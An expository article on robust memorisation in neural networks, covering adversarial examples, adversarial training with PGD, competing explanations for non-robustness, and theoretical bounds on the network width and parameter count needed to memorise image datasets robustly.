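# Why neural networks memorise their training data but not robustly: computational hardness, representational limits, data and model size

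## What robust memorisation is, and the rival explanations for its absence

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. Its output depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network's answers agree with the labels on a collection of examples. Researchers have known since 2017 that modern networks can fit even random labels. When every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is given a random label, so that a dog may be labelled an aeroplane, an ordinary image network trained with the same settings as for the true labels still reaches zero training error. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a network fitted 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Random labels follow no pattern,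 so fitting them requires memorising every example, as Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) put it in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*.

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still misclassify slightly altered copies of it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until the networks made no errors on the training images. They then searched for the smallest change to each training image that would change the network's answer. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, cut accuracy on the training set from 100% to 0%. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same networks. The altered images are *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model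 gets them wrong.

Researchers still disagree about why networks fit their training examples but not the points very close to them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and no strong universal defence against them. Part of the difficulty is that "robustness" refers to two different tasks.

### Two tasks, and the limit on both

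Write the training set as $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$, with $N$ examples whose inputs each consist of $d$ numbers, and let $p$ be the number of parameters in the network. A classifier $f$ *memorises* the set if $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$, whatever the labels are. It *robustly memorises* the set at radius $\mu$ if

$$f(x')=y_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|\le\mu .$$

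*Robust generalisation* makes the same demand of new examples from the same source $D$, and allows a small failure rate $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\mu\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The probability on the left is the classifier's *robust accuracy* on new inputs. The corresponding share of training examples is its robust training accuracy, and robust memorisation means a share of 100%.

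A network can memorise its training data robustly and still fail to generalise robustly. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a case of this in which some training examples are unlearnable for the network. The network memorises the noise in at least one of these examples, and its robust training error goes to zero, but its robust error on new inputs stays at one half or more, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Conversely, a classifier may do well on most new inputs and still fail to fit a few odd or mislabelled training examples.

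The double bars in the definitions stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The usual choices are the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. These can give quite different sizes for the same change, so a robustness radius means little without a named norm. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and shifting all of them by 0.031 (about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale) is a change of 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 1.7 in $\ell_2$.

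A larger radius leaves a classifier less room to switch between colours. Suppose a red example lies at 0 on a line and a blue one at 10. A classifier memorises them if it switches from red to blue anywhere in between, even at 0.1. Robust memorisation at radius 2 also requires every point within distance 2 of an example to have that example's colour. These points form an interval around each example (in higher dimensions, a ball), so the switch must fall between 2 and 8. At radius 4 it must fall between 4 and 6. At radius 6 the intervals overlap, and the point at 5 would have to be both red and blue.

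For a whole training set, let the *separation* $s$ be the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. The *robustness ratio* is the radius divided by half of that distance:

$$\rho=\frac{\mu}{s/2}.$$

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) works through the edge cases. Above $\rho=1$, the balls around some pair of differently labelled examples overlap, so no function can be right throughout both. At $\rho=1$ the balls touch, and a continuous function that equals the right label throughout each ball would need two values at the point of contact. This rules out ReLU networks, the standard kind, whose units output $\max(0,t)$, because they compute continuous functions. The radius and separation matter only through their ratio $\rho$. If every input is multiplied by 10, both distances grow tenfold, and dividing the first layer's weights by 10 gives a network of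 the same size with the same outputs on the new data as the old network had on the old data.

Real image data are well within the limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured separations in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and experiments usually use a radius of 0.031, which makes $\rho$ about 0.29. For MNIST at radius 0.1, the ratio is about 0.27. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it is about 0.66 after three bad examples are removed. Two of these are copies of the same image with different labels, which no function can memorise even at radius zero.

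Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist, and for two classes the argument is short. Let $r$ be half the separation, let $D_+(x)$ and $D_-(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the nearest positive and the nearest negative input, and set

$$f(x)=\frac{D_-(x)-D_+(x)}{2r}.$$

At a positive input, $D_+$ is 0 and $D_-$ is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so $f$ changes by less than 1 and keeps its sign. The *Lipschitz constant* of $f$, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input moves, is at most $1/r$.

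Applied to the training examples alone, this is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the data and gives each input the label of the closest stored example. So a robust memoriser exists for every $\rho$ below 1 and is easy to write down. The version for new inputs also requires the classes themselves to be separated, not only the samples drawn from them. No finite sample can establish that, but the smallest distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, which is encouraging.

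### Training against an attack

Ordinary training minimises the total loss $\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ is large when the answer is wrong. Nothing in that sum depends on what the network does slightly away from the data. *Adversarial training* replaces each term with the worst case inside the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\mu} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

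Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied the problem in this min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). If the sum gets close enough to zero, the network has robustly memorised the training set.

The hard part is the inner maximum, since the loss can have many separate peaks within one ball. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

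$$x'\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\Big(x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back into the ball if it has left. (This is the form for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.) After a few steps, seven in the case of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the training algorithm updates the weights on $x'$ in place of the original input. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the maximum exact: the gradient at the worst point is then a descent direction for the worst-case loss. ReLU networks with PGD satisfy neither condition, though Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily anyway.

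PGD may miss the worst point, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. On MNIST test images at radius 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from a single start and 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 restarts. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but there could still be an isolated worse point that gradients do not lead to.

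Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training with true labels gets CIFAR-10 networks to almost 100% robust training accuracy against PGD. This narrows what needs explaining. Ordinary training does not produce robust memorisation, but adversarial training can come close, at least as measured by PGD. Robustness on new inputs lags behind with both methods.

### The candidate explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possibilities for why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

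1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Identifying one requires too much training data.
3. Limited data would suffice, but identifying one from it is computationally intractable.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Their robust loss is averaged over newly drawn examples, so the list concerns robustness on new inputs. They argue against the first possibility by noting that people seem to classify images robustly with a low error rate. To support the third, they construct an artificial task and prove that a broad class of efficient learners fails on it.

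The list omitted the case where a robust classifier exists, and may even be known, but takes impossibly long to run on an input. Some of the list's compilers soon corrected this in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which changed the first entry to "No efficiently computable robust classifier exists." In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) keep the original and amended entries separate, which gives five possible "worlds". They warn that the division is coarse because it treats any polynomial running time as efficient.

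None of these lists includes the size of the network, although Mądry and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a boundary that separates whole balls has to be more complicated than one that separates only their centres, and so needs a larger network. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) made this a separate hypothesis, alongside data and computation. In one of its examples, each of $n$ coordinates equals the true label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. When $n$ is large, the sum of the coordinates almost always has the right sign. But on average the sum is only $0.02n$ away from zero in the right direction, and an attacker who may change every coordinate by 0.5 can shift it by $0.5n$. Every linear classifier has this weakness to some degree. Rounding each coordinate back to $\pm1$ before adding removes the weakness completely,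 but a linear classifier cannot do this rounding.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) gave the size explanation its formula in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. For random inputs on a sphere with random labels, a two-layer network can fit the data with about $N/d$ neurons. They conjectured that fitting the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about $N$ neurons, one per example. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a much more general version in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, for models whose weights are not enormous. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor. These results are about smoothness, which requires more than correct labels within a given radius.

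Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism that could connect a network's size to its fragility. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so moving along one concept's direction also affects others. In synthetic settings, this interference alone creates adversarial examples. In older theories, the cause is excessive linearity or a lack of training data off the surface on which natural images lie. These accounts describe how a vulnerable network fails but leave open what stops training from producing a better one, and they are compatible with more than one explanation on the list.

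Kim and colleagues give, for every $\rho$ below 1, a finite number of parameters with which a ReLU network can robustly memorise any $N$ examples. For a training set, "impossible for neural networks" can therefore only mean that no network of the kind and size in use can represent the solution.

| Explanation | On the training set it predicts | On new inputs it predicts | What would count against it |
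|---|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists, or none that runs in reasonable time | No obstacle while $\rho$ is below 1 | Every usable classifier fails, whatever its size, data or training | Any accurate and robust classifier for the task; for the amended version, one that also runs fast |
| Too little data | No obstacle | Robust accuracy trails the training figure and climbs as $N$ grows | A gap that stays as data grow |
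| Finding one is intractable | Good weights exist at the given size, but no fast method finds them | Fast learners fail even with ample data | A fast method that works on the task |
| Right algorithm not yet found | A new objective or optimiser succeeds with the same network | The same, with the same data | Proof that good weights do not exist at that size, or are too hard to find |
| Networks too small | Success comes with larger $p$ and fades as $N$ grows at fixed $p$ | Small networks fail under every training method | A network of ordinary size that succeeds at the usual radius |

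The intractability explanation in the table depends on what the learner is allowed to output. A learner that can store the training set can robustly memorise it simply by using the nearest-neighbour rule, so on training examples the only possible difficulty is finding the weights of a network of limited size. Experiments can hardly refute the "right algorithm" explanation, because a failed method rules out only that method.

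A shortage of data cannot explain why networks fail around their own training points. A network that robustly memorises 50,000 examples also robustly memorises any 10,000 of them, so additional examples only add constraints. They may also lie close to existing examples of another class, which reduces the separation and raises $\rho$ at a fixed radius.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called their four possibilities mutually exclusive, which is fair as they wrote them, because each is defined on the assumption that the earlier ones are false. Once network size is considered too, the explanations can overlap. Nakkiran notes that the hypotheses need not be disjoint, and gives the case in which gradient-based adversarial training fails although robust networks exist. The training method may be too weak, and the networks it produces may also be too simple to be robust. Size and computation can also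 trade off, if good weights exist in a small network but gradient descent can find them only in a larger one. Extra examples that help on new inputs also give the network more to memorise, which can require a larger network. A single network can also fail on new inputs for lack of data and fail around the training points for another reason.

Some of the evidence is therefore hard to attribute to a single explanation. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. They attributed this to limited capacity. It is equally possible that robust weights existed at that size and the training never reached them. This did happen in Dong and colleagues' experiments with random labels, where PGD training failed on a network that could fit the labels under another form of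 adversarial training.

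## How large a network must be to memorise robustly

The size a ReLU network needs to memorise robustly at a given ratio $\rho$ depends on what networks can represent, regardless of what training finds. The results below concern only the training examples. Theorists usually study the worst case. They ask how many parameters an architecture needs so that, for every dataset of $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions with ratio $\rho$, some choice of weights memorises the data robustly. Constructing such a network gives an upper bound. Finding one dataset that no smaller network can memorise robustly gives a lower bound, but this does not show that any particular collection of photographs needs a network that large.

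### The baseline without robustness

Plain memorisation is cheap. Older constructions used about $N$ parameters, and in 2021 Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir brought the number down to about $\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithms, with a network only 12 units wide. (The width of a network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer.)

Kim and colleagues start from a VC dimension argument, which shows that no construction can do much better. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. An architecture that can memorise any $N$ examples can label $N$ points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $N$. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in the 1990s that ReLU networks with $p$ parameters have a VC dimension of at most $c\,p^2$ for some constant $c$. Hence $N\le c\,p^2$, so $p$ must be at least $\sqrt{N/c}$.

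For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $\sqrt N$ is about 224. Arbitrary labels in ten classes for that many images carry about 166,000 bits of information, so a network with 224 weights would need some 740 bits of precision in each. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the network would need at least 5,200 of them.

The $\sqrt N$ construction is also fragile, which matters more here. It projects the data onto a line and memorises each point's position on it. When 50,000 points from a 3,072-dimensional space share one line, the gaps between neighbours are tiny, so a small change to an image can move its position past its neighbour's.

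### One tent per example

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, give a construction that works in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for any radius $\mu$ below half the separation $s$. Number the classes $1,2,3,\dots$ and write $[t]_+$ for $\max(0,t)$. For each training example $(x_i,y_i)$, define

$$E_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{s-2\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big([x_{ij}-x_j-\mu]_+ +[x_j-x_{ij}-\mu]_+\Big).$$

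The sum measures how far $x$ lies outside the ball around $x_i$, added up over the coordinates. Inside the ball it is zero and $E_i$ equals the label $y_i$. Outside, $E_i$ slopes down, so its graph is a tent with a flat top. The network's output is the highest tent at $x$, or zero if all the tents are below zero there:

$$F(x)=\max\big(E_1(x),\dots,E_N(x),0\big).$$

The classifier then returns the class number closest to $F(x)$.

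To check that this works, suppose $x$ is in the ball around an example $x_k$. The tent for $x_k$ has height $y_k$ at $x$, and tents for other examples of the same class are no higher. If $x_i$ belongs to a different class, it differs from $x_k$ by at least $s$ in some coordinate. In that coordinate $x$ is at least $s-\mu$ away from $x_i$, so it is at least $s-2\mu$ outside the ball around $x_i$. The slope is just steep enough to bring $E_i$ down to zero or below at that distance. The maximum is therefore $y_k$.

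In one dimension, take an example at 0 with label 1, an example at 1 with label 2, and a radius of 0.3. The separation is 1, so $s-2\mu=0.4$. The first tent is flat at height 1 from −0.3 to 0.3 and falls by 2.5 per unit of distance on either side. The second is flat at height 2 from 0.7 to 1.3 and falls by 5 per unit.

| $x$ | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $F$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
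| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −3.25 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The output is exactly right on both intervals, and the classifier switches at 0.6, in the gap between them.

Two identities turn the formula into a ReLU network. Since $\max(a,b)=a+[b-a]_+$, the network can keep a running maximum and compare it with one new tent at a time. And since $[x_j+C]_+=x_j+C$ when the constant $C$ is large enough, each layer can pass a copy of the input on to the next. Every example takes two layers. One has $3d+1$ units, which measure the distances outside the ball, copy the input and carry the maximum so far. The other has $d+2$ units and computes the new tent. The network therefore has width $3d+1$ and depth $2N+1$, and Yu and colleagues count

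$$(N-1)(12d+5)+2$$

non-zero parameters. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, that is about 1.84 billion, in a network 9,217 units wide and 100,001 layers deep. The training set itself consists of 154 million pixel values, so the network spends 12 weights on each. Typical image networks for CIFAR-10 have tens of millions of parameters.

Most entries in this network's weight matrices are zero. If we include the zeros, as a computer does when it stores the matrices in full, the total for CIFAR-10 is about 2.8 trillion. Some lower bounds discussed below hold only when the zeros are included.

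A computer can construct this network in polynomial time, without training. The biases contain the stored pixel values and the radius, and the slopes depend on the separation. The slowest step is finding the separation, which for CIFAR-10 means comparing 1.25 billion pairs of images. So computation is no obstacle at this size. For networks with just two hidden units, Yu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

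The slopes grow as $1/(s-2\mu)$, so the weights become huge when the radius approaches half the separation. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius this is harmless: $s-2\mu$ is about 0.15, and the steepest slope is about 67. For radii near the limit, Yu and colleagues have a different network, which handles two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$. It finds the nearest training example $x_w$ and outputs

$$F(x)=y_w\Big[1-\tfrac{2}{s}\|x-x_w\|_\infty\Big]_+ .$$

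The network's output has the correct sign at every radius below $s/2$, and its weights stay moderate. Its Lipschitz constant is $2/s$, the smallest possible, because two examples at distance $s$ have outputs that differ by 2. It has on the order of $Nd\log d$ non-zero parameters, close to the $Nd$ that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for smooth fits.

Neither network is much use on new inputs. The tents for CIFAR-10 reach zero once the distances outside the ball, summed over all 3,072 coordinates, reach 0.15. For a new photograph that differs from a stored one by 0.1 in only ten coordinates, this sum is 0.69. Almost every new photograph will therefore lie outside all the tents, where the output is 0 and the label is 1, like the point $x=2$ in the table. A guarantee for new inputs is much harder to achieve, and for some data sources it requires a network of exponential size.

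The great depth comes from handling the examples one after another. Networks with a single hidden layer can also memorise any separated dataset robustly, though they need more units than for plain memorisation. A single hidden layer of $N$ units can memorise any $N$ examples, but Yu and colleagues show that it is too small to memorise some datasets robustly when there are at least five classes and more than nine examples. Their dataset has points at $1,2,3,\dots$ on a line, with labels that alternate between 2 and 4 after the first few. The robustness radius is 0.4, so each point has an interval around it that extends 0.4 to either side. The output must stay within 0.5 of the label across each interval and change by at least 1 in the gap of 0.2 between intervals. The graph must therefore bend twice in or around every gap, once to become steep and once to level off. Each hidden unit adds one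 bend, so the network needs roughly $2N$ units.

The tents also depend on the norm. ReLU units can compute $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ distances exactly, because both consist of absolute values, sums and maxima. An $\ell_2$ distance needs squares, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Yu and colleagues extend the construction to $\ell_2$ by adding layers that approximate the squares. The number of non-zero parameters is then $Nd$ times a logarithmic factor that grows as the radius approaches its limit.

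### Why the first layer has to be wide

A network with $\sqrt N$ parameters can be 12 units wide, while the tents need a width of more than $3d$. Some of that width is unavoidable. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, with one row per unit, and every later layer receives only the result, so a network of any depth gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label if $Wx=Wx'$.

Suppose that in two dimensions the origin has label 1 and the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have label 2, and that the first layer has a single unit, which computes $x_1+x_2$. This unit is enough for plain memorisation, since the sum is 0 at the origin and 1 at the other two points. But the points $(0.25,\,0.25)$ and $(0.75,\,-0.25)$ both have the sum 0.5, so the network must give them the same label. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the first is 0.25 from the origin and the second is 0.25 from $(1,0)$, so robustness at any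 radius above 0.25, which here means a ratio above ½, requires them to have different labels. In the $\ell_2$ norm, each is 0.354 from its training example, so this problem arises only when the ratio exceeds 0.71. Choosing other weights for the unit does not raise either threshold.

The same dataset in $d$ dimensions, with the origin in one class and the $d$ unit vectors in the other, gives general lower bounds on the width. Yu and colleagues used it to show that, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm at a ratio of 0.8, networks narrower than $d$ cannot robustly memorise some datasets of more than $d$ examples. Kim and colleagues extended this to every ratio above ½ and to smaller datasets, showing that the first layer needs a width of at least $\min(N-1,d)$ for $N$ examples.

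In $\ell_2$ the requirement rises gradually with the ratio. A first layer with $m$ units maps a whole subspace of at least $d-m$ dimensions to zero. Project the $d$ unit vectors onto a subspace of $d-m$ dimensions, and the squared lengths of the projections add up to exactly $d-m$. At least one of them is therefore $(d-m)/d$ or more, and that unit vector lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the subspace. An attacker can cover this distance by moving the unit vector half the way and the origin the other half. The separation is 1, so twice the radius equals $\rho$, and robust memorisation requires $\rho\le\sqrt{m/d}$. For general $N$ the result is

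$$m\ \ge\ \rho^2\min(N-1,\,d).$$

With $d=3{,}072$ and $\rho=0.5$, the bound comes to 768 units for a dataset that one unit can memorise without robustness. Kim and colleagues also prove the bound for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where it is their best for ratios up to ½.

When $\rho$ is below roughly $1/\sqrt d$, the formula asks for less than one unit and says nothing. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied that range. They show that a ReLU network of width $k$, with $k$ below $d$, can robustly memorise every dataset in $\ell_2$ if

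$$\rho\ \le\ 0.15\,\sqrt{\frac{k-6}{d}}\;N^{-2/(k-6)},$$

and that for some dataset no network of width $k$ can do so, at any depth, if $\rho>4832\,N^{-2/k}$. Both conditions contain $N$ to a power of about $-2/k$. At a fixed width, the achievable ratio shrinks as the dataset grows. To hold the ratio fixed while $N$ grows, $k$ must increase in proportion to $\log N$, and at small enough ratios that is also sufficient.

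The positive half of the result depends on a linear map from $d$ dimensions to $k$ that keeps balls of different classes from overlapping. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma supplies maps that nearly preserve the distances between the training examples, with $k$ proportional to $\log N$, but this does not guarantee that the balls around them stay separate. Such a map can preserve the distance between two examples perfectly and still stretch another direction so much that the balls become long ellipsoids that overlap. Egosi and colleagues give an explicit example and prove a version of the lemma that covers the balls as well. After the projection, the rest of the network can memorise the lower-dimensional balls one by one.

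The proof of the negative half uses two nested spheres in $k+1$ dimensions, with one class spread over the inner sphere and the other over the outer sphere. If the examples are dense enough, every direction in those $k+1$ dimensions runs from a point in some ball of the first class to a point in some ball of the second. A linear map to $k$ dimensions must send one of these directions to zero, and the map then sends the two points to the same place. The number of examples needed to cover the spheres grows exponentially with $k$, which is why the result contains a logarithm.

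Yu and colleagues also prove that for any ratio, however small, some datasets require width $d$. In their construction, the examples of one class cover an entire shell around an example of the other. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with $d$, so $\log N$ is comparable to $d$ and the result is consistent with a logarithmic width.

The constants make the lower bound weak at realistic sizes. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, a width of 50 is enough for a ratio of about 0.011, while the lower bound at that ratio requires only two units. At width 12, the width of the $\sqrt N$ construction, the lower bound rules out ratios above $4832\,N^{-1/6}$, which is less than 1 only when $N$ exceeds about $10^{22}$. The theorem proves that constructions of constant width lose robustness as the data grow, but it gives no useful limit at the size of any image collection.

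### Parameter counts across all ratios

Kim and colleagues bound the number of parameters needed for robust memorisation in the $\ell_2$ norm, for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Their main results include parameters equal to zero in the count. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors and the $d$ parameters that any network needs to connect to its inputs. Its bounds assume that $N$ is at least $d$.

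| $\rho$ in $\ell_2$ | With CIFAR-10's $N$ and $d$ | Enough for every dataset | Necessary for some dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ | up to $7\times10^{-8}$ | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | up to 0.0036 | $N$, or $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ with a small error | $\sqrt N$ |
| from there to 1 | above 0.0036 | $N d^2\rho^4$ | $\rho^2d^2+\sqrt N\cdot\min\big(1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\,\sqrt d\big)$ |

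At very small ratios, memorising robustly does not require a larger network. The construction projects the data to about $\log N$ dimensions, lays a grid over the result and numbers the cells. It then uses the $\sqrt N$ method to memorise which cell numbers go with which labels. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from one cell number to the next, and this makes it unreliable near the cell walls. If the balls are small enough, the grid can be shifted so that all $N$ of them stay clear of the walls.

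Larger balls do not all fit inside the grid's cells at once. In the middle range, the construction therefore takes the examples in groups and shifts the grid for each group. Balls outside the current group may cross a wall, and a thin slice of such a ball can then get the wrong label. Kim and colleagues can make these slices as thin as they like, but they measure error as the share of a ball's volume that is wrongly labelled. A random change would almost never land in a slice, but an attacker who searches for one might find it. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than robust memorisation, which allows no errors anywhere in the ball. If the network can use units whose output jumps, the construction has no such slices. Egosi and colleagues' construction gives strict robustness in this range with ReLU units alone, and Kim and colleagues calculate that it needs about $N$ parameters.

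For large ratios, the exponents in $Nd^2\rho^4$ come from projecting the balls to $m$ dimensions. An orthogonal projection leaves the radius of a ball unchanged, while a suitable one shrinks the distances between the centres by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$. The balls stay apart as long as $\rho\le\tfrac25\sqrt{m/d}$, so $m$ must be proportional to $\rho^2d$. Memorising $N$ balls in $m$ dimensions then takes about $N$ layers with $m^2$ weights each, which gives a total of order $N(\rho^2d)^2=Nd^2\rho^4$. The width is about $\rho^2d$, which agrees with the lower bound on the first layer when $N$ exceeds $d$. For large datasets, the required width is therefore known up to logarithmic factors, but the required number of parameters is not.

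The lower bound in the last row of the table has two parts. The term $\rho^2d^2$ comes from the first layer, which has at least $\rho^2d$ units with $d$ incoming weights each. The other term strengthens the VC argument, because a pair of large balls fixes the labels of more than two points. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and the data contain two training examples in five dimensions, one with every coordinate equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and the other its negative. Half the distance between them is $\sqrt5$, so the radius is $0.9\sqrt5\approx2.01$. Each of the five standard unit vectors is at distance exactly 2 from one of the examples, and so lies inside that example's ball. The signs of the coordinates determine which ball, so with the right choice of signs, robustly memorising the two examples gives the five unit vectors any desired labels. In general, the pair fixes the labels of about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ points,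 up to a maximum of $d$. At $\rho=0.3$ that is only one point, so the argument does not improve on the $\sqrt N$ baseline.

A large gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. Near $\rho=1$, with CIFAR-10's $N$ and $d$, the formulas give about 9.4 million parameters as necessary and 470 billion as sufficient, a factor of $N$ apart. If only non-zero parameters count, the first-layer term drops out, because a wide layer may consist mostly of zeros. The formulas then give $\sqrt{Nd}$, about 12,000, as necessary and $Nd$, about 154 million, as sufficient. Kim and colleagues leave the gap as an open problem.

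The hidden constants also weaken the saving at intermediate ratios. For ratios between $1/(5\sqrt d)$ and $\tfrac13$, the proof reduces the dimension by random projection only when $d$ is at least $600\ln N$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, that threshold is about 6,500, but the data has only 3,072 dimensions, so the proof instead uses Yu and colleagues' $\ell_2$ construction in the full space.

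### Where image datasets fall

Yang and colleagues measured class separations in $\ell_\infty$, so only the $\ell_\infty$ results apply directly to their measurements. By Kim and colleagues' bounds, at least one dataset with the same $N$, $d$ and $\rho$ requires the first-layer width given in the last column of this table. The radius 0.031 is 8/255.

| Dataset | $d$ | Separation | Radius | $\rho$ | Width bound |
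|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.27 | about 57 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.29 | about 260 |
| SVHN, without three bad examples | 3,072 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.66 | 3,072 |

CIFAR-10 at the usual radius is in the range where the width bound still grows with $\rho^2$. It would pass $\rho=½$, where the bound jumps to the full dimension, at a radius of about 13.5 brightness steps. SVHN is already past that point, as is MNIST at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

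Common image networks easily meet these width bounds. Their first layer is usually convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Even 16 filters on a 32-by-32 image produce 16,384 units.

Worst-case theory does not settle whether a network with tens of millions of parameters is large enough to memorise CIFAR-10 robustly at a radius of 8 brightness steps. Kim and colleagues' upper bounds for $\ell_\infty$ hold only when $\rho$ is below $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and corresponds to a radius of half a step. At 8 steps, the guarantee that applies is for Yu and colleagues' network, which has 1.84 billion non-zero parameters. The lower bound of 260 first-layer units, with 3,072 inputs each, gives only about 800,000 parameters, including zeros.

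The exact $\ell_2$ ratio for CIFAR-10 depends on the $\ell_2$ separation, which the $\ell_\infty$ measurements limit but do not determine. The two images that are 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ are at most $0.212\sqrt{3072}\approx11.8$ apart in $\ell_2$, so the $\ell_2$ separation is no more than that. Any $\ell_2$ radius above about 0.021 therefore puts CIFAR-10 in the last row of Kim and colleagues' table, where the number of parameters needed rises with $\rho$. Changing every coordinate by a single brightness step already moves an image by 0.22 in $\ell_2$. The range where $\sqrt N$ parameters suffice ends at a radius below one millionth, far smaller than the brightness steps in image files.

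All these ratios depend on the closest pair of differently labelled images, but most images are farther than that from any image with a different label. Real classes also have structure that the worst-case datasets lack. Both facts suggest that CIFAR-10 with its true labels needs fewer parameters than the worst case. So does Dong and colleagues' near-perfect robust fit of its training images, as measured by PGD. Regardless of structure, random labels can make the task harder, because two nearly identical pictures of the same car may receive different labels, which raises $\rho$.

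## Theorems that tie network size to smoothness

Under robust memorisation, a network's output can change as steeply as necessary between the balls around the training examples. The theorems known as the law of robustness concern a stricter property, a small Lipschitz constant.

If a network outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at every training example and has Lipschitz constant $L$, its output keeps the correct sign at every point closer than $1/L$ to an example. Smoothness is therefore sufficient for a robust fit, but not necessary. The law is about fitting the training examples, and only two of its extensions, both from 2026, have substantial implications for new inputs.

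### One neuron per example

Bubeck and colleagues conjectured more than the two extremes of $N/d$ neurons for a bare fit and $N$ for a smooth one. With high probability over random inputs on the unit sphere and labels of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen by coin flips, they expect every two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits the data to have a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$c\,\sqrt{N/k}$$

for some constant $c$. The bound is about $\sqrt d$ for the smallest networks that can fit the data, and it falls to a constant only when $k$ is about $N$.

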